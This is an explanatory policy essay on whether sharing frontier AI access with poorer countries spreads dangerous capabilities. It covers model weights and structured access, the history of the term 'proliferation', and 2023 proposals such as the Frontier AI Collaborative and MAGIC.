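# Proliferation risk in sharing frontier AI access as a global benefit

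## What does sharing frontier AI mean, and why might it spread danger?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, but many governments, international bodies and AI developers think people elsewhere should benefit too. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) uses the term "benefit sharing" for deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social gains. Supporters have different reasons. The United Nations' advisory body on AI wants faster development and more self-determination for poorer countries, while officials in the Trump administration have wanted American AI in emerging markets to counter rivals' influence there.

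AI is also dual-use, meaning people can use it for both good and harm. A programme that spreads its benefits may therefore spread the means of doing harm. Policy writers use the term "proliferation" for the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, groups or people.

### Models, weights and compute

A developer makes a language model by training a program to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called model weights, to improve its predictions. The finished weights are stored in a large file, and anyone with a copy can run the model or alter it by training it further on chosen examples, which is called fine-tuning.

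Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Dennis and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for the compute that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs vastly less, so Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Frontier AI Regulation* that far more people have the resources to misuse a frontier model than to create one, though they noted that running one still tends to require data-centre hardware.

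"Frontier AI Regulation" defines the term more narrowly than everyday usage does, as highly capable general models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. That definition suits regulators, who have to act before anyone knows what a new model can do. But it builds possible danger into the name, while the everyday meaning leaves open whether a particular strong model is dangerous, which is one of the things in dispute.

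### What a country receives

When a country gets access to a hosted model, the weights stay on the owner's servers. People use the model through an app, and local firms can build products on it through an application programming interface (API). The owner can refuse some requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and correct faults. Policy writers call this arrangement structured access. Much of the world can already buy it. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which Dennis and colleagues put at a fifth or more of average income in low-income countries.

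A copy of the weights makes the recipient much more independent. It can run the model on its own machines, adapt it to local languages, and keep using it if the supplier loses interest or falls out with the recipient's government. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports openness partly because it lets communities in developing regions study and adapt frontier AI, and so take part in its development. However, the owner can no longer correct the copies that others hold. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), safety updates are feasible while a system remains under control, but not after its weights have spread.

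*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a halfway arrangement in which a licensed organisation in each participating state would hold the model and offer local users an API. Inspectors would watch the licensee for copying of the model and for fine-tuning that gives it dangerous capabilities, much as nuclear inspectors watch power plants for diverted material.

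Chips don't come with a model, but recipients can use them to train, adapt or run one. Dennis and colleagues point out that this flexibility is a large part of the chips' appeal. A donor can adjust or withdraw access to chips in a distant data centre, but has much less control over chips it has shipped.

University partnerships, research grants and published methods can teach recipients how to build models. These skills take years to develop and nobody can take them back, though the people who have them can emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 figure that only one in five AI researchers trained in India remained there. Know-how that amounts to a trade secret is more sensitive. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists critical algorithmic insights alongside model weights as things whose use is very hard to prevent once the public or malicious actors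 have them.

Benefit sharing can also mean money, such as a share of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them. The technical forms do little good unless a society has the skills, infrastructure and local firms it needs to gain from a technology. Development specialists call this absorptive capacity. About a third of the world's population still lacks reliable internet access.

### Where the word "proliferation" comes from

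In the 1860s, "proliferation" was a biological term for the formation of cells by budding or division, and by the early twentieth century it was associated with cancer. Pelopidas (2011), in *The Oracles of Proliferation*, dates its first use for nuclear weapons to April 1961, when the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter used it in place of the older "dissemination". The nuclear sense of the word was linked to sharing from the start, since Wohlstetter's article that month was titled *Nuclear Sharing: NATO and the N+1 Country* (1961). The N+1 country was the next state to get the bomb.

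For three decades, "proliferation" referred mainly to nuclear weapons. According to Mutimer's *Reimagining Security* (1994), its meaning broadened around the Gulf War, when a Canadian proposal in February 1991 put chemical and biological weapons, missiles and build-ups of conventional arms on a single agenda. Writers on AI have since extended the term to a capability that exists as software.

Pelopidas thinks the metaphor of proliferation has misled experts. It likens the spread of nuclear weapons to cells multiplying by themselves, and experts who think in these terms tend to forget that a state gets the bomb because people in its government decide to. He argues that they have overestimated how many states would arm and that they neglect the states that changed course, such as South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal.

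His warning applies only partly to AI. Model weights are files that can be copied at almost no cost, so the biological picture fits them better than it fits warheads, but people still make choices at each step. Anderljung and colleagues list three routes by which AI capabilities spread: open release, reproduction by another developer, and theft. Their examples spread at very different speeds. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms. An open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about two years to appear. That second case looks mostly like good news for biology, and they say that some of their examples may be beneficial or benign. The spread of a capability is proliferation in the worrying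 sense only if the capability is dangerous.

### The argument for a conflict

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, stated the problem compactly while discussing a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international public-private body that would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it. Such a body might struggle to spread the benefits without spreading dangerous technology, they wrote, if the most powerful systems are "general purpose, dual-use, and proliferate easily". Written out in full, the reasoning has five premises:

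1. Much of the benefit of frontier AI comes from its general capability.
2. The same capability can do serious harm.
3. Sharing access passes the capability on.
4. Some recipients will misuse it or let it leak.
5. The harm crosses borders.

If all five are true, sharing the main benefit of frontier AI also exposes people outside the recipient country to added danger, and they had no say in the decision. Sharing may still be right, because the benefit may far outweigh the danger and withholding a useful technology also harms people. The argument does not establish how large the added danger is.

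Suppose an AI model is very good at finding flaws in software. A hospital keeps its patient records on old programs with flaws that nobody has noticed, and the staff who defend its network want to use the model to find those flaws so they can fix them. An extortion gang wants to use the same model to find the flaws, lock the records and demand payment. The model's owner wants to help hospitals in poorer countries.

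The hospital gains from *general capability* because finding an unknown flaw takes a broad grasp of code. A simple scanner that checks for known flaws would be safer to share, but it would miss unknown ones and could not help an overstretched technician write the repair. How far this holds outside computer security is an empirical question. The relevant evidence includes comparisons of general models with narrow tools, for example in crop disease or medical diagnosis, and the record of what countries have gained from access so far.

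The *capacity for harm* is clear here, since attackers and defenders both start by finding the flaw. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a large international assessment, criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In 2025 an AI agent placed in the top 5% of teams at a major cybersecurity competition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Still, the balance could go either way. Anderljung and colleagues allowed that flaw-finding might eventually help defence more than attack, provided defenders find and patch flaws faster than attackers find and exploit them. A hospital with two technicians and machines it cannot switch off may not manage that. The quantity to measure is uplift, meaning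 how much better someone performs a task with an AI system than with the other means available. Experiments that compare people with and without a model are the most direct evidence. They matter for both attackers and defenders, because a gang that already has good tools gains less from a better one.

Whether *access passes the capability on* depends heavily on the form of access. A gang that obtains the model's weights gets every capability the hospital has. If the model is hosted, the gang needs an account and has to get past refusals and monitoring, perhaps by posing as a hospital. Tests in which skilled people try to defeat these safeguards give direct evidence of how hard that is. For weights, the tests should check whether any safeguard survives fine-tuning by someone trying to remove it.

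*Misuse or leakage* can happen even if the hospital is honest. A contractor might sell a login, or an intruder might copy whatever the hospital stores. Ho and colleagues add that it may be difficult to protect a widely deployed model from imitation, where someone trains a cheaper model on its answers. Stanford researchers did this in March 2023, building Alpaca from LLaMA for less than $600, though Alpaca only resembled ChatGPT and did not equal it. The relevant evidence is the history of thefts, leaks and resold accounts, and how well vetting has worked. Experts tend to be pessimistic about containing dangerous capabilities once they have proliferated. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 specialists, judges containment infeasible at that point.

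A leaked model can harm people outside the country that received it. An extortion gang, for example, can attack a hospital on another continent. If the harm stayed within the receiving country, its government could weigh the risk for itself, and outsiders would have little standing to object. Ho and colleagues infer that national regulation alone may fail to manage such risks, even within a single state. Dennis and colleagues observe that the damage could fall hardest on low- and middle-income countries, which have fewer resources to respond, so the intended beneficiaries of sharing may have the most to lose from it. Data on where attackers operate and whom they hit would show how serious this risk is.

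### How the premises come apart

Each of the five premises can be true or false independently of the others, and much depends on what someone proposes to share. A cash transfer from AI profits passes on no capability, and if the recipient buys AI services with the money, the ordinary conditions of sale apply. The argument doesn't apply to a narrow tool that identifies crop disease either, because farmers can have that benefit without a general model. Chips and training give the recipient no dangerous capability at first, but they may help it build one later, outside the supplier's control.

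Releasing a model's weights openly leaves its owner least able to limit misuse. If the model's capabilities are dangerous, this form of sharing creates the most severe conflict between spreading benefits and preventing harm. The conflict largely disappears if the capabilities are harmless or if gangs can already get something equally good. Existing access also reduces the benefit of sharing. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing may be redundant where AI spreads widely through the market anyway, and a hospital that could already download an equivalent model gains little from receiving another.

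The danger of sharing a model also changes over time. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. A model that finds software flaws would be reckless to publish this year but might be safe to publish once software makers have used it to fix the flaws it can find. Anderljung and colleagues compare this to how security researchers keep a newly found flaw quiet until the company has had time to fix it.

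The hospital could get much of what it needs without receiving the capability. It could send its programs to a service that the model's owner runs and get back a list of flaws and their fixes. The gang would gain nothing from this unless it could pose as the owner of the hospital's software. But the hospital would have to show its code to a foreign company and depend on that company's continued goodwill. A government that wanted AI sharing for technological self-determination would get little of what it asked for.

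## Why did benefit sharing become a proliferation question in 2023?

Early advocates of AI for everyone imagined that somebody would build very capable AI and that the resulting wealth and discoveries would go to all. People would benefit from the AI without having access to it, as a hospital does when it sends its code away and gets back a list of repairs from an AI system. In 2023, several proposals went further and sought to spread access to the systems themselves. In the same months, other writers were explaining why a dangerous system would be hard to contain.

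### Sharing what AI produces

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the older idea its best-known wording in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Under his "common good principle", people should develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human cognitive abilities, only if everyone stands to gain from it and it serves ethical aims that most people could accept. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he wanted support for such a principle early, while nobody knew who stood to gain most. He also thought an international AI project might need to be almost completely isolated from the world. The two ideas are compatible because people can benefit from an AI system without having access to it.

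*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed turning this kind of aspiration into a legal commitment. AI firms would promise in advance to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The rate would rise in steps, like an income tax, as a firm's profits grew relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. In the paper's worked example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion.

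| Band of profit, as a share of gross world product | Portion of that band the firm donates | Amount owed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion on the next $2.41 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | The firm does not reach this band |

The total is about $488 billion a year. A firm could afford to sign because the windfall is so unlikely. If the chance of such profits is 1%, the expected cost is about $649 million in present value, roughly 60% more than the most generous American corporate donor gave in 2015. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that taxing the windfall might be better overall, and that firms might dodge the pledge through creative accounting. But they thought the Clause had one advantage over most taxes, which was that its money could cross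 borders.

The Clause doesn't give anyone a dangerous capability, but its recipients could wait a long time. The 20% rate starts only when a single firm's profits exceed 1% of world output, and until then poorer countries would have no more access to AI than they already got through the market. A donation also wouldn't give them any control over the technology.

Before 2023, writers could treat the distribution of benefits and the spread of danger as separate topics. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) discussed the risk that superintelligence might lead to the invention of a "doomsday device" that anyone could build cheaply. It covered this risk under the heading of efficiency and economic equality under the heading of allocation. The danger in that scenario came from what the AI might invent, regardless of who had been promised a share of the proceeds.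 Some earlier work did consider sharing the technology itself. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* examined openness about source code, data and capabilities, and judged the short-term effects mostly beneficial but the longer-term ones complex. That paper was about how developers should publish, however, and had little to do with what rich countries owed poor ones.

### From the spring calls to the summer papers

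OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so by early 2023 there was a product to share. People with an internet connection in any country could see what they might gain from using it, or lose by going without. Investment was also large. The investor Ian Hogarth counted at least eight organisations that had raised a combined $20 billion in 2023 to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system able to do any intellectual task that humans can.

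Sharing profits began to look like only one option among several. *Democratising AI*, a March 2023 paper, lists it as one meaning of "democratising" the technology. It gives reasons for sharing profits, including narrowing the gap between leading and lagging nations and compensating the people whose writing and art trained the models.

Calls for international control came next. In April, in the *Financial Times* article *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth (2023) complained that a few private companies were making decisions that could affect everyone on Earth, with no democratic oversight. He thought the companies' leaders would welcome government intervention. On 22 May OpenAI published *Open AI’s Statement on the Governance of Superintelligence*, a short essay by its chief executive, president and chief scientist, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023). They expected the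 world to need "something like an IAEA" (the UN's nuclear watchdog). This authority would inspect any effort above a certain capability or amount of compute, and could restrict how widely a developer deployed its system (International Business Times, *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*). They also suggested a global project launched by major governments (The Decoder, *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*). The same month The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, urged countries to cooperate both to manage AI's risks and to share its benefits.

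Hogarth and the OpenAI leaders were mainly concerned with control, but writers were already borrowing institutions from nuclear policy that had been built to promote a technology while stopping its spread. Concerns about sharing AI and stopping its spread came together in July. Ho and colleagues proposed their Frontier AI Collaborative, which would distribute advanced AI, and Anderljung and colleagues published the fullest account so far of why dangerous AI would proliferate. Five people, including Ho, co-wrote both papers. Another of the five, Robert Trager, also led a proposal that year for international certification of countries' AI rules.

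### Why a dangerous model would spread

Anderljung and colleagues first argue that a company might release a model without knowing that it is dangerous. Developers can predict that a larger model will be better overall, but not which abilities it will gain. As language models grew, they suddenly became able to do modular arithmetic, unscramble words or answer questions in Farsi, although some researchers dispute that the jumps are real. Models also improve after release. Users discovered that a model solves more problems when asked to reason step by step, and programmers connected models to search engines and calculators.

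The safeguards may then fail. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but some users find wording that avoids a refusal. Often the request doesn't reveal the user's intent, since a company writing to its staff and a propagandist writing to voters may both ask for persuasive copy.

The capability can then leave the developer's control. Anyone who gets a copy of the weights avoids the cost of training. Keeping the weights private delays other developers, but Anderljung and colleagues found that they commonly matched or beat a new result within one to two years. Many of the best models used simple algorithms and freely available data, so imitators faced few technical barriers. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Google's DeepMind appears to have had a stronger model. A thief could get the capability even sooner, because a model is already worth stealing before its release.

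Finally, the capability reaches users such as criminals or a hostile government. Regulators can fine a hospital or a software company, but they have little power over these users. If someone discovers the danger only at this stage, nobody can recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that governments should step in during development, with safety standards, registration and possibly licences.

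Their evidence that AI capabilities spread was much better than their evidence that the capabilities were dangerous. They accepted that the models then in use did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety, so their argument was a forecast about later models. The GPT-3 example also shows a capability spreading from one wealthy laboratory to another, not to criminals such as an extortion gang. Their clearest case of misuse was StyleGAN, a generator of realistic human faces that the chipmaker Nvidia released openly in February 2019. Fake social media accounts with StyleGAN faces turned up later that year, which was harmful but not catastrophic.

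Anderljung and colleagues said their proposals applied most directly to the United States, and they were not writing about poorer countries. They called the open release of AI models potentially "an important public good", because it lowers costs and lets academics study large models and hold their developers to account, and they wanted tighter restrictions only for frontier models. Still, their reasoning applies directly to a scheme for sharing frontier models abroad, because the weights can leak from any new holder and the sponsors may not know how dangerous a model is when they hand it over.

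### What governments agreed at Bletchley

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit the British government hosted at Bletchley Park. They recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control them. They were especially concerned about the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

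They also wanted everyone to benefit from AI, and named health, education and food security among the areas that could gain. They supported efforts to close the digital divide and help developing countries build their capacity to use AI. Capacity building can range from a training course to a national data centre, and the signatories did not discuss whether some kinds might also spread the capabilities that worried them. They could leave that question open because the declaration promised no country a model, chips or money. Their practical commitments were to identify shared risks, study them together and develop their own national policies.

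### One developer for the whole world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (October 2023) proposed the opposite of wider access. A single international body would develop all of the world's most advanced AI and share the benefits among its member states, and everyone else would have to stop developing it. Governments would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size, and would impose export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment against countries that refused to join or broke the rules.

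The facility would be cut off from the internet. Its scientists would undergo strict background checks and lifestyle monitoring, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. They would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to build provably safe versions, and move on to stronger models only if they succeeded. Member states would first receive scientific results, such as medical discoveries from narrow AI systems, once the consortium had checked that releasing them was safe. Sharing such knowledge with one more country costs almost nothing. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) presented the same body as a way to bring powerful AI under democratic oversight.

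MAGIC deals with proliferation by having only one place from which a model can leak. But it gives up a great deal:

- **Countries would lose the right to build advanced AI themselves.** The proposed limit was 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform in training. As Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report, the European Union's AI Act applies its "systemic risk" category from 10²⁵, ten times higher. The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved, so the ban would reach smaller and smaller projects.
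- **The benefits would go to signatories only.** The proposal invites every nation to join, but a country that stayed out would get export controls in place of medicines.
- **Membership would not mean access.** Hausenloy and colleagues admit that inclusion may conflict with security. Their answer is to let many states join the moratorium and few people into the most advanced research. Even researchers from member states would see results only after vetting.
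- **Research could slow down.** They acknowledge that many competing groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one centre, and that safer designs may be less capable.

They also set aside the question of whether governments would ever agree to this. As evidence that states can keep a large secret, they cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The example is awkward because Soviet spies inside the project passed bomb designs to Moscow.

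MAGIC would do little about AI that already exists, because its main purpose is to prevent humanity from losing control of very powerful systems. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that weaker models can be misused, but think human oversight can largely control them. A gang that wanted to break into a hospital could keep using the models it already had. If the consortium did build a safe general-purpose system, they expect that member states might deploy it across their economies. Many countries would then have access to a powerful dual-use system that could help users do harm even if it never acted against their wishes, and the consortium would face the proliferation problem it had postponed.

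Proposals for a single developer continued after 2023. Scholefield and colleagues describe two that would give one international laboratory sole permission to build AI above a certain level of compute or risk.

### Was proliferation the central problem?

Proliferation got less attention in the 2023 texts than later debate might suggest. Anderljung and colleagues covered it last of the three problems they named. Hogarth discussed dual use briefly, but he mainly objected to the power of a few companies. Hausenloy and colleagues made non-proliferation part of their design, but they too argued from unequal power, writing that developing countries struggle to restrain global technology firms on their own.

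Ho and colleagues, who stated the conflict between benefit and danger most directly, listed two main challenges for their Collaborative. The first was the obstacles to benefiting from AI, and the second was the spread of dual-use technology. Building the absorptive capacity that many countries lack would take substantial resources, so Ho and colleagues doubted that the Collaborative would help poor countries more than other development programmes. They worried about proliferation most in connection with a more speculative aim, giving a broad coalition of states cutting-edge AI to reduce the dangers of a race between rivals.

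Proliferation was therefore the central problem for people who wanted to share the strongest general systems, but cost and infrastructure came first for a health ministry with few engineers and an unreliable power supply. Those obstacles also make the proliferation risk harder to justify, because they reduce the benefit of sharing more than the danger. A thief, unlike a health service, needs only a copy of the weights and some rented chips to use a model. A donor that sent a powerful model to a country unable to use it could add to the danger everywhere while doing that country almost no good.

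## What was the Frontier AI Collaborative, and how would it have kept benefit and hazard apart?

In July 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed the Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private body for sharing advanced AI. They also proposed three other institutions: a panel to assess AI's opportunities and risks, an organisation to set and monitor safety standards, and a joint project on safety research. They described the Collaborative in only a few pages, without a budget, charter or list of members, and left open whether a new or existing organisation should do the work.

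Three of the eleven co-authors worked at Google DeepMind and a fourth at OpenAI, two of the companies the Collaborative would probably have had to buy from. They did not oversell the idea, and Ho (2023) repeated the paper's warning about proliferation when announcing it in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*.

### What the Collaborative was for

One aim was to spread beneficial technology. Many societies cannot afford to develop advanced AI, so they depend on private developers, and Ho and colleagues gave three reasons why those developers may serve them badly:

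- The products may not suit them. A model may reflect the wrong values, handle their languages poorly or work badly in their part of the world.
- The price may be too high for the benefits to spread widely.
- Firms protect their trade secrets by limiting how deeply outsiders can use a model. Some restrict their APIs so that nobody can train an imitation, which may also prevent people from building socially useful applications.

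The Collaborative would have pooled money from member states and development programmes to fill these gaps. It could have paid AI companies for access or for new work, set prices that poorer countries could afford, and worked with local businesses, charities and governments to find out what people needed.

The other, more speculative aim was to give countries a legitimate international channel to powerful AI. Ho and colleagues suggested that governments might agree to regulate AI more strictly, or to restrict its military development, in return for membership and access to the Collaborative's safe technology. A neutral coalition with strong AI of its own might also ease a race between rival states, because falling behind would matter less. The Collaborative could use its systems to protect people, for instance by repairing flaws in critical infrastructure, detecting disinformation campaigns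 or checking whether countries obeyed AI rules.

They thought this protective work would be especially useful if many groups became able to train dangerous models. They cited estimates that the cost of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, the $78 million of compute used to train GPT-4 would cost under $8 million two years later and under $1 million after four.

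Ho and colleagues' precedents included Gavi, which funds vaccination in low-income countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Gavi negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies and uses advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if a company develops it. An AI body could similarly promise to buy a medical assistant that works well in Hausa. The nuclear precedents were the International Atomic Energy Agency's reserve of reactor fuel and the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946 to control nuclear activities worldwide.

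*International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new AI bodies, classes Gavi and the Global Fund as unrestricted distributors, which may even direct their help to whoever needs it most. It classes the nuclear fuel bank as a conditional distributor, a type that suits goods people could misuse. The Collaborative would have had to be both, even though Gavi judges a country by how much it needs the product and a fuel bank has to judge whether the country can be trusted with it.

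Ho and colleagues didn't specify whether a member would receive accounts on a hosted model or a copy of its weights. They wrote about pricing access to models, which suggests accounts, but also about putting control of cutting-edge AI in the hands of a broad coalition, which suggests more than accounts.

### How it might have spread danger

Ho and colleagues named two ways a widely shared model's capability could leak. Someone could imitate the model, as with Alpaca, or steal its weights from any of the machines that deliver it to users. Each new member country would bring more users who might imitate the model, and perhaps more machines worth attacking.

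Imitation is a problem for the Collaborative because one of its purposes was to get around the restrictions that firms use to prevent imitation. Suppose it persuaded a company to let universities in member states study a model closely and adapt it for rural clinics. A rival developer with a contact at one of those universities could then study the model too. The company might therefore refuse, or charge far more. Ho and colleagues noted that developers may be unwilling to export to countries whose rules they consider unsuitable, because they fear misuse and theft of their secrets.

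The protective work carries a greater danger, since a model that can find and repair flaws in a power grid's software would also be useful to an attacker. Ho and colleagues argued that systems strong enough to protect against dangerous AI may pose "an exceptional misuse risk", because developers would probably make them from highly capable general models. Even a tool that only checks whether data centres follow the rules would carry this risk if it were a general model with some extra training, because anyone who stole the weights could retrain it for another purpose.

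So the Collaborative would face its worst proliferation problem in the projects meant to reduce danger. A translation service for farmers could run on an older, weaker model, but a system meant to keep pace with attackers who use frontier AI would have to be close to the frontier itself.

### The safeguards, tested against the aims

Ho and colleagues offered five safeguards:

1. The Collaborative should have a clear mandate and purpose.
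2. Its members should understand the risks of present and future models, and what those risks mean for distribution and security.
3. It should restrict the movement of its model weights.
4. It may need to exclude states that are likely to use AI in non-peaceful ways.
5. It may need to make participation in a governance regime a condition of membership.

Only the rule about weights directly limits what a user can do with a model. The others concern who belongs to the Collaborative and what they understand or promise. Ho and colleagues discussed further safeguards for the separate AI Safety Project, whose researchers might otherwise copy a company's weights or learn how to reproduce its model. They suggested dividing up information, structuring access to models and reviewing work internally, and noted that some safety research needs only an API. They did not apply these ideas to the Collaborative,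 although elsewhere they mentioned "safe forms of access" as something the world might explore in the longer term.

A clear mandate works best for a body with one aim. Governments could tell an agency for spreading benefits to choose the least dangerous tool for each need and refuse anything stronger. But an agency meant to steady relations between rival powers would need something close to the best AI available, because a weak system wouldn't reassure a state that feared falling behind. The Collaborative had both aims, so a mandate precise enough to decide which models it should acquire would probably have to favour one over the other.

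The requirement that members understand the risks would be hard to meet, because many of the countries that most need the Collaborative have few AI specialists. They would have to rely on richer members, or on the companies, to tell them which models are dangerous. The requirement is still useful politically, since members who accept from the start that the Collaborative will withhold some systems are less likely to feel cheated when it does. But understanding the risks doesn't protect against bad intentions, and a government that learns how well a model finds software flaws may want it for espionage.

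Restricting the movement of weights would have little effect on the daily work of the hospital in the earlier example, though the hospital would lose the independence that comes with having its own copy. The restriction would make theft harder but would not stop a gang with a valid account from misusing the model. It also fits poorly with the hope of a neutral coalition, because the state hosting the servers could cut off the other members in a crisis. The members could try to run one secure site jointly, but the Collaborative would start to resemble MAGIC, the single world developer that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed three months later.

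Excluding a country whose government seems likely to use AI for aggression reduces the benefit most directly, because its doctors and farmers lose access along with its army. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, wherever they live. They open by contrasting the obstetric forceps, which a family of London surgeons kept secret for more than three generations to protect their business, with the three-point seat belt, which Volvo let other manufacturers use without paying royalties. The comparison shows the harm in withholding a useful invention, but neither device is of much use to a criminal. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also accept that governments should restrict some uses of AI, such as those that help authoritarian states watch their citizens. They therefore seem to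 favour blocking particular uses over shutting out whole countries, if the Collaborative could do that.

It is also unclear which states the exclusion would cover. Many governments want AI for their armed forces, including the governments of the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models. A strict reading would keep out the states whose companies would supply the Collaborative, while a loose one would let the founders exclude anyone they distrusted. The exclusion would not affect the extortion gang if it operated from a member state.

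Exclusion makes more sense as a way of keeping powerful AI from an aggressive government. Even then it has a drawback, because the excluded states may be the ones most inclined to race, and the Collaborative would have nothing to offer them for slowing down. Ho and colleagues noticed a similar problem with their proposed standards organisation, since a club of like-minded countries can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to bring in others later.

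Making membership conditional on good governance turns a benefit into a bargaining tool. A government with a small civil service might be unable to write and enforce strict AI rules. Its people would then go without help because their state was weak, even though that weakness is a reason to help them. Ho and colleagues suggested that a standards organisation could give countries financial and technical support to meet its standards, which would reduce the problem.

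The legitimate channel, by contrast, is partly meant for bargaining, but the offer may not sway the right states. *International AI Institutions* describes a related argument by Stafford and Trager, who compare AI with nuclear energy. A country with a clear lead can share technology with others in return for their staying out of the race, and they accept because they have little hope of winning. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard effect". A country close behind the leader matters most in a race but would have less reason to accept. A bargain with the laggards could still be worthwhile, particularly if falling costs would otherwise let them build dangerous systems later. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could share wealth instead of technology, which might discourage a race without passing on the capability.

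To enforce its conditions, the Collaborative would also need to be able to take something away from members that broke their promises. It could close an account, but it could not recall model weights that a government had already copied. If it used access as an incentive, it would therefore need some kind of structured access, whether or not its founders had planned for it. Each member would then depend on the body's goodwill, and a broad coalition could not easily hold the technology as its own if members could lose access to it.

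Ho and colleagues judged the Collaborative's viability as a home for legitimately controlled technology "unclear". They wrote that it would depend on balancing technology powerful enough to improve international stability against the need to manage the proliferation of dangerous systems.

### Would access have helped?

Ho and colleagues' doubt about absorptive capacity would remain even if every safeguard worked perfectly. They wrote that the obstacles facing underserved populations "run much deeper than access alone", so the Collaborative would also have to learn what each member needed and support local businesses that could turn a model into something useful. They thought the Collaborative "may indeed be a viable way" of spreading AI's benefits, which is a weaker claim than saying it would be a good use of the money.

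Gavi's work is easier in this respect because a vaccine, once given, protects a child whose family knows nothing about immunology. An AI model that finds software flaws helps the hospital only after a technician has run it on the right programs, checked its answers, and installed the repairs without stopping machines that patients rely on. If the two technicians have no time for this, the hospital doesn't benefit from having access. A fair test would compare the Collaborative with spending the same money on something else, such as a third technician, but Ho and colleagues gave no figures for that.

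Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that, as a form of help, technology can have advantages over money, because overseas aid often comes with conditions and distortions, and over institutional reform, which may take decades. Their evidence includes telephones, which have helped people in low-income countries earn a living, get information and deal with emergencies. Phones are a favourable case, however, because most buyers already had people they wanted to call.

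People have a strong claim to a technology when they need it to meet their basic needs. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think AI is not yet important or widespread enough for that to be true in most cases, though it may become so. They also hold that people are entitled to material benefits, not just the opportunity to benefit, so a Collaborative that opened millions of accounts which few people could use would fail their standard.

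Several later proposals begin with skills and infrastructure. In July 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, reported to the General Assembly on voluntary ways to fund a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" in every country, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. Guterres's report took up the UN AI advisory body's earlier idea for a Global Fund on AI. In February 2026 he asked for $3 billion to help developing countries with needs such as skills, data and affordable computing power, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

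The United States also offers help with using AI, but as part of selling its own. Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* describes the American AI Export Program, which offers financing to importing countries and sends a "tech corps" within the Peace Corps, the US volunteer service, to help them use AI in public services. This help addresses the absorptive-capacity objection, and the seller has a commercial reason to keep providing it. But a foreign government that accepts it also takes on American technology, so the programme is not the neutral coalition that Ho and colleagues had in mind.

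### What governments and researchers proposed instead

Early responses to the Collaborative mostly repeated caveats already in the proposal. *International AI Institutions*, citing Ho and colleagues, describes balancing proliferation risk against meaningful benefit as a challenge for benefit-sharing bodies in general. It adds that some researchers complain that countries in the Global South are included in AI initiatives without the resources to participate properly, and it predicts the same complaint against any body that distributes AI, especially one that sets conditions.

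The benefits of AI also received less attention than its dangers, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted of international governance as a whole. By the end of 2026, no organisation appears to have combined sharing the benefits with limiting the dangers as the Collaborative would have done. Governments and researchers have tended to pursue the two aims separately, with broad membership for capacity building and narrow membership for frontier models.

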